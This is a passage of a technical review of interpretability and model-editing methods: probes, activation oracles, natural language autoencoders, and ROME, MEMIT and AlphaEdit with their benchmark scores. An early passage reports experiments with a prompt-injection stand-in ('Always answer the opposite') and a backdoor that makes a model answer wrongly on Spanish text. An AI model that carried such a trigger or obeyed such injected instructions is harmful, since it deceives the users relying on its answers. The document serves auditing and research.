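| Stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, backdoored model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

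Many of the errors on stories come from failing to recognise the values in the text. In Spanish, the food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of texts, and the occupation probe found the right occupations in 74%. If the four domain probes failed independently, their errors alone would limit exact match to about 0.35, not far above the actual 0.26. Pairing values with people depends heavily on the Hessian. Replacing the Hessian-based subspace with a random one lowered the Jaccard index on templates from 0.99 to 0.33, the score a method would get if it recognised every value but assigned half of them to the wrong person.

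In the last four rows, the researchers gave the model a reason to answer wrongly. In three, they put "Always answer the opposite" before the text, as a simple stand-in for a prompt injection. In the fourth, they trained the model to give wrong answers whenever the text was in Spanish, a backdoor that an English-speaking user might never notice. In both cases, the model's answers changed drastically, but the decoded propositions changed much less.

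Both tests somewhat favour the probes, though. A model that reliably gives the wrong occupation for Greg has to represent the right one to avoid it. An attack that changed how the model initially processes the text could corrupt the propositions too.

The test on gender bias suggests the same. The texts stated the gender and occupation of two people, and the researchers compared the model's answers about gender with the binding score between each occupation and the words "male" and "female". Both were more accurate when the text fitted a stereotype, but the score was much less biased. So some of the bias seems to enter when the model pairs people with attributes and some when it answers, and a probe can bypass only the latter.

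The method also covers only three relations, with 14 to 60 values in each domain, and it can't distinguish the country where someone was born from the one where they live. Every test text has two people. With three people, the score doesn't clearly separate the second from the third, even though swapping their activations within the same subspace switches the model's answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that the 50 directions may include some unrelated to binding or miss some that matter.

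### One token can describe two people

Propositional probes assign each attribute to one person. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether a single token can carry facts about several people. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as calm or brave, without naming it. They saved the activations from layer 45 of 64 at the full stops, and trained a probe to predict the trait of every character introduced so far.

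A model might encode "calm" in one way on the sentences about George, who is calm, and in another way on the sentences about Mark that follow. The probe therefore contains several linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that decides how much to rely on each slot:

p = softmax(Σₖ αₖ Wₖᵀh), where α = softmax(Rᵀh)

Here h is the activation, Wₖ is the classifier for slot k, R is the character's router and p is the predicted probability of each trait. The training doesn't specify what each slot should do. With one slot, the probe was right 29.7% of the time over all characters and positions, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four.

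Two of the slots took on clear roles. What Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot predicted a character's trait almost perfectly from that character's own sentences. Their prior-entity slot predicted it with high accuracy from the next character's sentences. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable deep into the text. The two slots read from nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. So the activations at the full stops in Mark's description encode that Mark is honest and, along different directions, that the previous character is calm.

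The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The slots weren't tied to either speaker, and the model didn't treat speakers' descriptions of themselves differently from other descriptions. Extra slots also improved the probe's accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

### Available information and used information

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses the copy of George's trait on Mark's sentences, using short lists that give each character one trait. In one list, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, and Carol and David follow. For the question "Who came after Alice?", they took activations from a version in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so that David was the right answer. Patching these activations into the original list at only the tokens about Bob and David moved the model's answer towards David. The effect was stronger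 when they patched the attention keys than when they patched the content that attention copies. This suggests that the model finds Bob by attending to a token marked as coming after Alice.

The copy also helped the model detect contrasts between characters. When the researchers altered Bob's tokens to encode the previous character as the opposite of cool, the model became more likely to report that two neighbours had conflicting traits. This happened when they changed the input to the MLP layers, but not when they changed the attention keys and values.

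Direct questions gave different results. The researchers took activations from a list in which Alice was tall, patched them into one in which she was funny, and asked the model whether anyone was tall. Patching Alice's own tokens pushed the model towards "yes". Patching Bob's tokens had almost no effect, although a probe can read Alice's height from them. The results were similar when the model had to name the tall character. When the model recited the whole list, altering the information a character's tokens carry about the previous character also changed nothing.

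The likely reason is that the model finds the tall character by using attention to search for tokens that encode "tall" in the current-entity slot. Bob's tokens encode Alice's height along other directions, so the search misses it. This normally doesn't matter, because Alice's own tokens are still in the text.

Models can do worse when two facts have to share a token. A reader can easily tell what Bob prepares from "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", but Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open models often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, usually answered correctly even when the facts shared a token, though Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how. A model that reasons in writing can also avoid the problem by restating the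 facts separately.

A probe can therefore succeed at Bob's tokens even if the trait belongs to Alice, and even if the model doesn't use that copy of the trait for the question at hand. To check whether the model uses it, an auditor has to patch the copy and ask the kind of question they care about, since the same copy affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but not to "Is anyone tall?"

### Stored facts that surface with a name

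So far, the facts have come from the prompt. When a text mentions Miles Davis, a model may also retrieve from its weights that he played the trumpet, and that information can appear in the activations at his name. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula can often extract it. If s is the activation at the name and o is the vector from which the model predicts the answer, then for some relations

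o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W and offset b are specific to the relation, here "plays the instrument", and are the same for every musician. The researchers estimate them from a handful of examples by measuring how small changes in s affect o. This method tends to underestimate the effect, so the factor β corrects for that. Applied to a new musician's activation, the formula predicts which instrument the model would name.

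The formula reproduced the model's answers for most subjects in about half of the 47 relations tested. It did badly on others, such as who runs a company, even when the model could answer. So if the formula fails to find a fact, the model may still hold it in a more complicated form. Where the formula works, it sometimes reveals the stored fact even when a misleading prompt makes the model state something else.

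Before trying to read a stored fact about an entity, an auditor may want to know whether the model has one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this in Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active on the names of athletes, films, cities and songs that the model had stored facts about, and others on names it had none for. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline questions about known entities, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about unknown ones.

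A model can recognise the name "Hogwarts" and know a great deal about the school without taking it to be real. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tests whether a model takes something to be real through its behaviour, by comparing how likely the model is to continue "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" with "real" or "fictional". The paper also uses a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, to check whether models internally flag an implanted fact as false.

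### Asking a second model to read the activations

All the methods above need someone to decide in advance which attributes to look for. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations at placeholder tokens and then ask a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?" They trained their oracles on about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about a hidden system prompt, classified a text, or predicted the words before or after the activations.

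An oracle could answer by reconstructing the input text from the activations, so a good test has to rule this out. To do so, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes, such as favourite food and country of origin. They then gave each model only "My name is" and a person's name, and passed its activations to an oracle that had never seen the biographies. The oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained reader was right about 5% of the time on the open models.

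When asked directly, the open models answered over 80% of the same questions correctly. The oracle therefore missed most of what they could report, although some of that information may not have been in the activations at that point. The models' own accuracy also depended on the question format, and fell to near chance when the questions were changed to yes-or-no.

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, which makes the low accuracy a bigger problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in separate tests, rewording the question moved oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. A question also suggests an answer, so an oracle asked whether the model believes that Bob is a criminal can produce a plausible reply from the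 question alone.

### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduce, avoids such leading questions. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short description z, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(z)‖²

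where R is the reconstructor. A description that captures more of the activation gives a smaller error. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be readable or true, so the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude and then penalise drift from that starting point.

The AI company Anthropic has used these descriptions to audit its Claude models before release. In one audit, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The model had apparently come to treat the user as a Russian speaker, and the investigators later found faulty training data that explained the behavior.

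Descriptions are much less reliable about who did what. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, they contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. A description might correctly identify the topic as Korean dynastic records but name a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were right more often when they were about the theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens.

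In September 2026, Lek, Xia and colleagues, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models in two ways. One AI judge answered multiple-choice questions about the text using only the autoencoder's description. Another compared each claim in the description with the text.

| Model | Accuracy of answers from the description | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the description they take up |
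|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The two results are compatible because the questions were about broad features such as topic, sentiment and tense. A description can get these right and still invent the details that matter to someone checking a model's beliefs about a particular person. For example, one source text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

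The judge counts a claim as unsupported if it isn't backed by the source text, even if the model had retrieved it as a stored fact. For example, if a text only mentions Miles Davis and the description adds that he played the trumpet, that claim counts as unsupported. The table therefore measures how far a description departs from the text, which may exaggerate how often it misreports the model. The invented names are still errors, since the text contradicted them.

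Lek and colleagues attribute the inventions to the training objective, which rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. For example, a wrong name that resembles the right one may still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. In three autoencoders they trained, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also rewards descriptions for narrowing down which activations are possible. It limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in usefulness.

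Another remedy is to reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training for Qwen3-8B in which an AI judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked less well because the descriptions became vague and gave the judge less to fault.

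They also tested whether descriptions reveal information that a model represents but can't readily report. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B identified an author's age group or native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The advantage may be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

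In another test, Qwen3-8B invented a record that it couldn't look up and presented it as real. Some descriptions of its activations referred to "mock license records", which suggests the model represented the record as made up. On transcripts without inventions, the same check gave a false positive about 1% of the time.

An auditor can also check whether the model uses the information in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's plan for a rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. If a description says Bob lives in Thailand, an auditor could change the country to Peru in the same way and ask the model for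 the capital of the country where Bob lives. If the model answers Lima, the edited information affects what it says about Bob. If it still answers Bangkok, the description may be wrong, or the edit may have failed, as about half of the rhyme edits did.

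## Locating and rewriting one stored fact in the weights

Changing a model's activations affects only the text it is processing, so giving every user a different answer about the Space Needle requires changing the weights. Locate-and-edit methods look for the few weights that a model uses to recall a fact and rewrite only those. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It reliably makes a new answer to a direct question more probable than the old one. Such edits do less well on stricter tests, and an edit can succeed at a layer where the model doesn't seem to have stored the old fact.

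### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

To find the weights, Meng and colleagues use a form of patching called causal tracing. The experimenter runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the experimenter saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as they enter the network. The model loses track of what the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
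3. In the restoration run, the experimenter adds the noise again but puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and lets the model finish.

The effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of how much each activation affects the answer. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8%. At the most effective token and layer, restoring a single vector recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points.

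Effects were strong at the last token of the prompt in the late layers and at the last token of the entity's name in the middle layers, around layer 15. The first is unsurprising because the model computes its answer there. To see which components were responsible, the researchers restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, over ten layers at a time. At the last token of the name, restoring the MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6.

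Meng and colleagues also restored the vector at the end of the name while holding the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring it in the lowest layers no longer had any effect, but restoring it in higher layers still worked. The vector from the lowest layers therefore helps only if the MLPs in the middle layers can process it. They conclude that these MLPs take in a vector that identifies the entity and add information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

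Individual facts don't always match the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", at the start of the name. For some other facts, no token in the name stood out.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same site in two newer models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also found it in two diffusion models, where the effect was weaker and more spread out. Diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

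### How the attribute reaches the answer

Causal tracing finds activations that can bring an answer back, but it doesn't follow the information from one token to the next. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this by cutting connections. They stopped the last token of a prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Their results for GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J suggest three steps, which they illustrate with "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple:

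1. **Enrichment.** The early MLPs add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name.
2. **Passing on the relation.** Attention carries information from "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt. Blocking attention to the words outside the name reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%.
3. **Extraction.** In somewhat later layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to pull the matching attribute out of the enriched vector. Blocking attention to the name in these layers reduced the probability by up to 60%.

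Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

To see what enrichment adds, the researchers translated the vectors into words by applying the model's final prediction step to them early. In GPT-J, the vector for the American football player Joe Montana gave words such as "quarterback", "NFL" and "retired". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring words for an entity also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. The share was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J when the researchers instead used the average of the name's token vectors from before the first layer.

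In this example, the model processes the name before it reaches "is owned by", the words that determine which attribute it will need. It therefore gathers many attributes in advance. An edit at the name has to change one of them and leave the rest alone, so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris but still describes it as a tower.

Geva and colleagues also found that the attention heads that extract attributes often encode links between entities and attributes in their own weights. Some of a model's information about Beats Music may therefore be stored in attention weights, which ROME doesn't change.

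### Deriving the ROME update

ROME changes only one matrix, W, the second of the two matrices in a single layer's MLP. It treats W as a memory that maps a key k, its input vector, to a value v = Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the entity and the value contains information about it.

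To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key for the name by putting 50 short random texts in front of it, running the model on each, and averaging the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the MLP's output at that token. The search penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", which helps the model keep describing it as a tower.

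The last step is to change W so that it maps k to v and disturbs other associations as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys that W receives in ordinary use, and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, so W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error under the condition that Ŵk = v. The standard method for such a condition adds a term with an unknown vector Λ:

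ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ

and therefore, since C is symmetric,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply both sides by k and use the condition Ŵk = v:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one W currently gives. C summarises which directions the ordinary keys use and how heavily. Nobody can list all those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying C by a constant leaves Ŵ unchanged, so only the relative sizes of its entries matter.

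A small example shows what C does. Suppose keys and values have two dimensions instead of thousands, and

W = identity, C = diag(4, 1), k = (1, 1), v = (3, 1)

In ordinary use, keys rely on the first direction more heavily than the second. The calculation is:

- C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1)
- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- v − Wk = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)
- Λ = (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0)

The change Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has rows (0.4, 1.6) and (0, 0), so the new matrix has rows (1.4, 1.6) and (0, 1). It maps k to (1.4 + 1.6, 1) = (3, 1), as required. The output for the commonly used direction (1, 0) moves by only 0.4, while the output for the rarer direction (0, 1) moves by 1.6. Without C in the formula, both outputs would move by 1, and the squared disturbance summed over the ordinary keys would be 5 instead of 3.2.

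"Rank-one" means that the whole change is one column vector times one row vector, so the edit pushes the output for every input x in the same direction, Λ, by an amount (C⁻¹k)ᵀx that depends on how much x overlaps with the edited key. This suggests two ways an edit could go wrong. A reworded prompt may give the Space Needle a slightly different key, such as (1, 0.5), whose output shifts by only 60% of the intended amount. The edit will also shift the output for another tower partly towards Paris if that tower's key overlaps with the Space Needle's.

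An edit also changes the link in only one direction. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, the model still uses the old association when a question names the city and asks for its famous landmark, and changing that takes a second edit.

### Rewriting thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its scores on GPT-J held up for ten successive edits but were getting worse by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which rewrites many facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

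Within a layer, MEMIT solves for the whole batch at once. If K₁ contains the keys of the new facts and R the gaps between the wanted values and the current ones, the change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ again summarises the ordinary keys, multiplied by a number that sets how much weight old associations get relative to new ones. ROME forces W to map the new key exactly to the new value, whereas MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new pairs. With the numbers from the example and C₀ = diag(4, 1), the edited matrix maps k to about (2.1, 1), only part of the way to (3, 1).

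MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, which avoids one large change to a single matrix. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing suggested that the MLPs matter most. It first computes the vector that the model would need at the end of the name, after layer 8, to give the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the needed change, runs the model again, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains. It continues in this way until layer 8 supplies the rest.

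Owners of a model may also want to edit it repeatedly as facts change, so that each batch lands on top of earlier ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to keep such edits away from everything the model should retain. Let K₀ contain the keys of the facts to preserve, which they estimate from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. If a change satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's output for those keys stays exactly the same. To find such changes, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keeps those with an eigenvalue of zero. These are the directions that no preserved key uses, known as the null space. A matrix P projects every edit onto them. The formula no longer has to balance new facts against old ones, so C₀ drops out:

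Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of facts from earlier edits, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the ordinary keys never used the second direction, so that C was diag(4, 0). If we ignore the limit on the size of the change, AlphaEdit would put the whole change in that direction. The new matrix would have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), which maps k to (3, 1) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged. With C = diag(4, 1), the ordinary keys use both directions, so the projection allows no edit.

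Eigenvalues in a real model are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count anything up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. The protection also covers only knowledge whose keys lie in the directions that the Wikipedia sample uses.

### The standard scores

Most of this work reports three scores on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome:

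- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- **Paraphrase success** is the same share for reworded prompts.
- **Specificity** is the share of prompts about similar entities, such as the Louvre, for which the true answer remains more probable than the new one.

| Model and edits | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
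|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| | ROME, repeated | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| | MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B, 2,000 edits in sequence | None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
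| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Before 2022, editing methods usually either failed on reworded prompts or changed similar entities too. ROME largely avoided both problems. After it changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. The model still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. When an existing method called MEND made the same edit, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist.

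These scores compare only two answers, so an edit counts as effective if "Rome" rises to 2% and "Paris" falls to 1%, even when the model would write something else. A model that ranked the two answers at random would score 50% on all three measures, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that an edit was half successful. Repeated ROME ended up at this level after 10,000 edits.

A model can score high on efficacy and still be broken. In the MEMIT experiments, Meng and colleagues also made the 10,000 changes by ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 99.4% on efficacy and 77.0% on paraphrases. The resulting model could no longer write usable text, a failure that the scores in the table don't show. They checked for this separately by measuring how repetitive the generated text was and how closely it resembled reference articles, and MEMIT did well on both measures.

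### What edited models write

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edits by letting the model write its own answers. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier evaluations. The study attributes the gap mainly to teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts the next one. If an edit says that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, the tester supplies "Inter" and the model only has to continue with "Miami". Teacher forcing also ends the test at the length of the correct answer, so a model that would have continued with "or Barcelona" can still pass.

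Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit with its published code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026). After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, the efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores closely matched those originally reported, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. They suspected a fault in the code's text generator. Replacing it seemed to fix the unedited model's output, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. They couldn't determine whether the edits or a remaining bug caused this.

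They also tried models that the original work had not tested:

| Model, after 2,000 edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 48.9% | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.3% | 48.2% | 55.2% |

Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. AlphaEdit assumes that the effect of a change to W reaches the stream without rescaling, which may explain the failure. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because that model scored close to 50% on all three measures before any editing, so the fault may lie in how the test measures its probabilities. At 5,000 edits, efficacy dropped to about 50% in all four models that Suresh and Hariharan edited that many times. By 10,000 edits it had risen again to 98% in GPT-J and 69% in LLaMA3-8B, while GPT-2 XL and Llama3.2-3B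 stayed just below 50%. They couldn't tell whether GPT-J had recovered or the test was faulty.

Edited models can also pass tests in which they generate text freely, at least when the answers are short. Park and Jo made 500 edits at once with a version of MEMIT adapted to diffusion models, then judged the text that two edited models wrote. One model gave the new answer in 82 to 86% of cases and the other in 93 to 95%, depending on the generation settings.

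However, nearly all the answers in CounterFact are short. In the version Park and Jo used, 98% of the new answers are a single token in LLaMA-3's vocabulary. Editing worked less well on longer answers, and the drop was much larger in the diffusion models than in comparable models that write from left to right. The method had optimised each edit for a completely blank answer, but a diffusion model fills in a long answer over several steps, so it also works from partly filled versions. Including those versions when computing the edit restored much of the performance.

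These 2026 tests used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest current models. They also mostly used direct questions. An edited model often fails when a question requires combining the new fact with another one. For example, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 XL edited with ROME had 61.5% accuracy on direct questions and 12.5% on questions that chain several facts.

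### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also took ROME's success as support for their account of how and where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They tried edits at many layers and tokens, and the edits worked best at the last token of the name. Edits around layer 18, close to the site that causal tracing had identified, carried over best to reworded prompts.

Their comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether it holds for individual ones. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each of them. Many appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to rewrite each fact at nine different layers, and measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

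score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Tracing results barely help predict how well a fact can be rewritten at a given layer. They should help if tracing shows where a fact is stored and storage determines where to edit. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the one ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

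ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the result could reflect how little variation there was to explain. But it also held when Hase and colleagues scored reworded prompts and similar entities instead, and when they used another dataset, another way of locating facts, and GPT-2 XL.

Another objection is that overwriting a fact may not require knowing where it is stored, while erasing or strengthening it should. Hase and colleagues tested erasing and strengthening, along with a task that made the model give the answer it had produced in the corrupted run. Tracing results had no useful relationship with edit success in any of these tasks. The relationship was clearest in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which an edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the entity's name. Even there, tracing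 explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer did.

The layer does matter for rewording. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, applied ROME at four layers of GPT-J and tested 100 facts:

| Layer edited | Efficacy | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.5% |
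| 15 | 97% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 94% | 73.0% |

They suggest that a reworded prompt can give the entity a different key from the one ROME edited, so the change to W no longer matches it. If tested only on the original wording, layer 20 would have looked almost as good as layer 5.

This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues. Some layers are better to edit than others on average, but tracing a particular fact doesn't help to choose among them. Park and Jo likewise found that the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced site, and they chose the layers for each model by trying them out.

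Hase and colleagues propose that an edit can work at a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact because it overrides the fact instead of replacing it. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer could outweigh what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones and researchers can't freely swap them around. They leave the explanation open.

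### Understanding storage and controlling it

Causal tracing drew researchers' attention to the last token of the name, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens, so Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is useless. Tracing found strong effects in both MLPs and attention, and researchers needed editing experiments to show that MLPs were the better target. Understanding the mechanism therefore helped them design a method that works on direct questions, but it didn't show which layer to edit for a given fact. Anyone editing a fact has to find the layer by testing several on reworded prompts and similar entities.

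The results also weaken a common test of claims about where a model stores knowledge. Researchers often say that a component holds some piece of knowledge, edit that component, and count a change in the model's answers as confirmation. But ROME works at almost every layer of GPT-J, so a successful edit at layer 6 shows only that layer 6 can influence the answer. To show that layer 6 is special, researchers would have to show that the same edit fails at other layers.

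Whether an edit overrides a fact or replaces it matters most to someone who wants to remove information. If an edit makes a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris by outweighing "Seattle", the weights that produced "Seattle" may still be there. A prompt that produces a different enough key for the Space Needle could then fail to trigger the edit and bring back the old answer.

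## Testing whether an edit changes what follows from it

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Researchers call these further changes the ripple effects of an edit, and the standard scores for efficacy, paraphrase and specificity don't measure them. To measure them, a tester needs a wider set of questions and has to decide beforehand which answers should change, which should stay the same and which the edit leaves open.

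### A test set for one edit

Take an invented case. A model learned in training that Ada Keller works for Soliane, a firm in Lyon. She has since moved to Marevo, a firm in Porto, and someone edits the model to match. Each firm has one office, where all its staff work. A tester could ask:

| Kind of question | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which firm does Ada Keller work for? | Marevo |
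| Paraphrase | Who is Ada Keller's employer? | Marevo |
| Alias | Which firm does Dr A. M. Keller work for? | Marevo |
| Two-hop, edited fact first | In which city does Ada work? | Porto |
| Two-hop, edited fact last | Ada wrote a book on canal locks. Which firm does the book's author work for? | Marevo |
| Reversed | Who works for Marevo? | A list that includes Ada |
| Must stay fixed | Where was Ada born? Which firm does her old colleague Bruno work for? | Same as before |
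| Undetermined | Where does Ada live? | No single right answer |

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, a paper from November 2026, gives a reason to score the two kinds of two-hop question separately. When the edited fact comes last, the answer is the text that the edit trained the model to produce. When the edited fact comes first, the model has to treat Marevo as a firm it knows something about and get from there to Porto.

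The tester should also ask these questions before the edit. If the model never knew that Marevo is in Porto, the tester can't learn anything about the edit from a wrong city afterwards. A useful control is someone who already worked at Marevo. If the model can name the city where that person works, it can infer Porto from Marevo.

### RippleEdits

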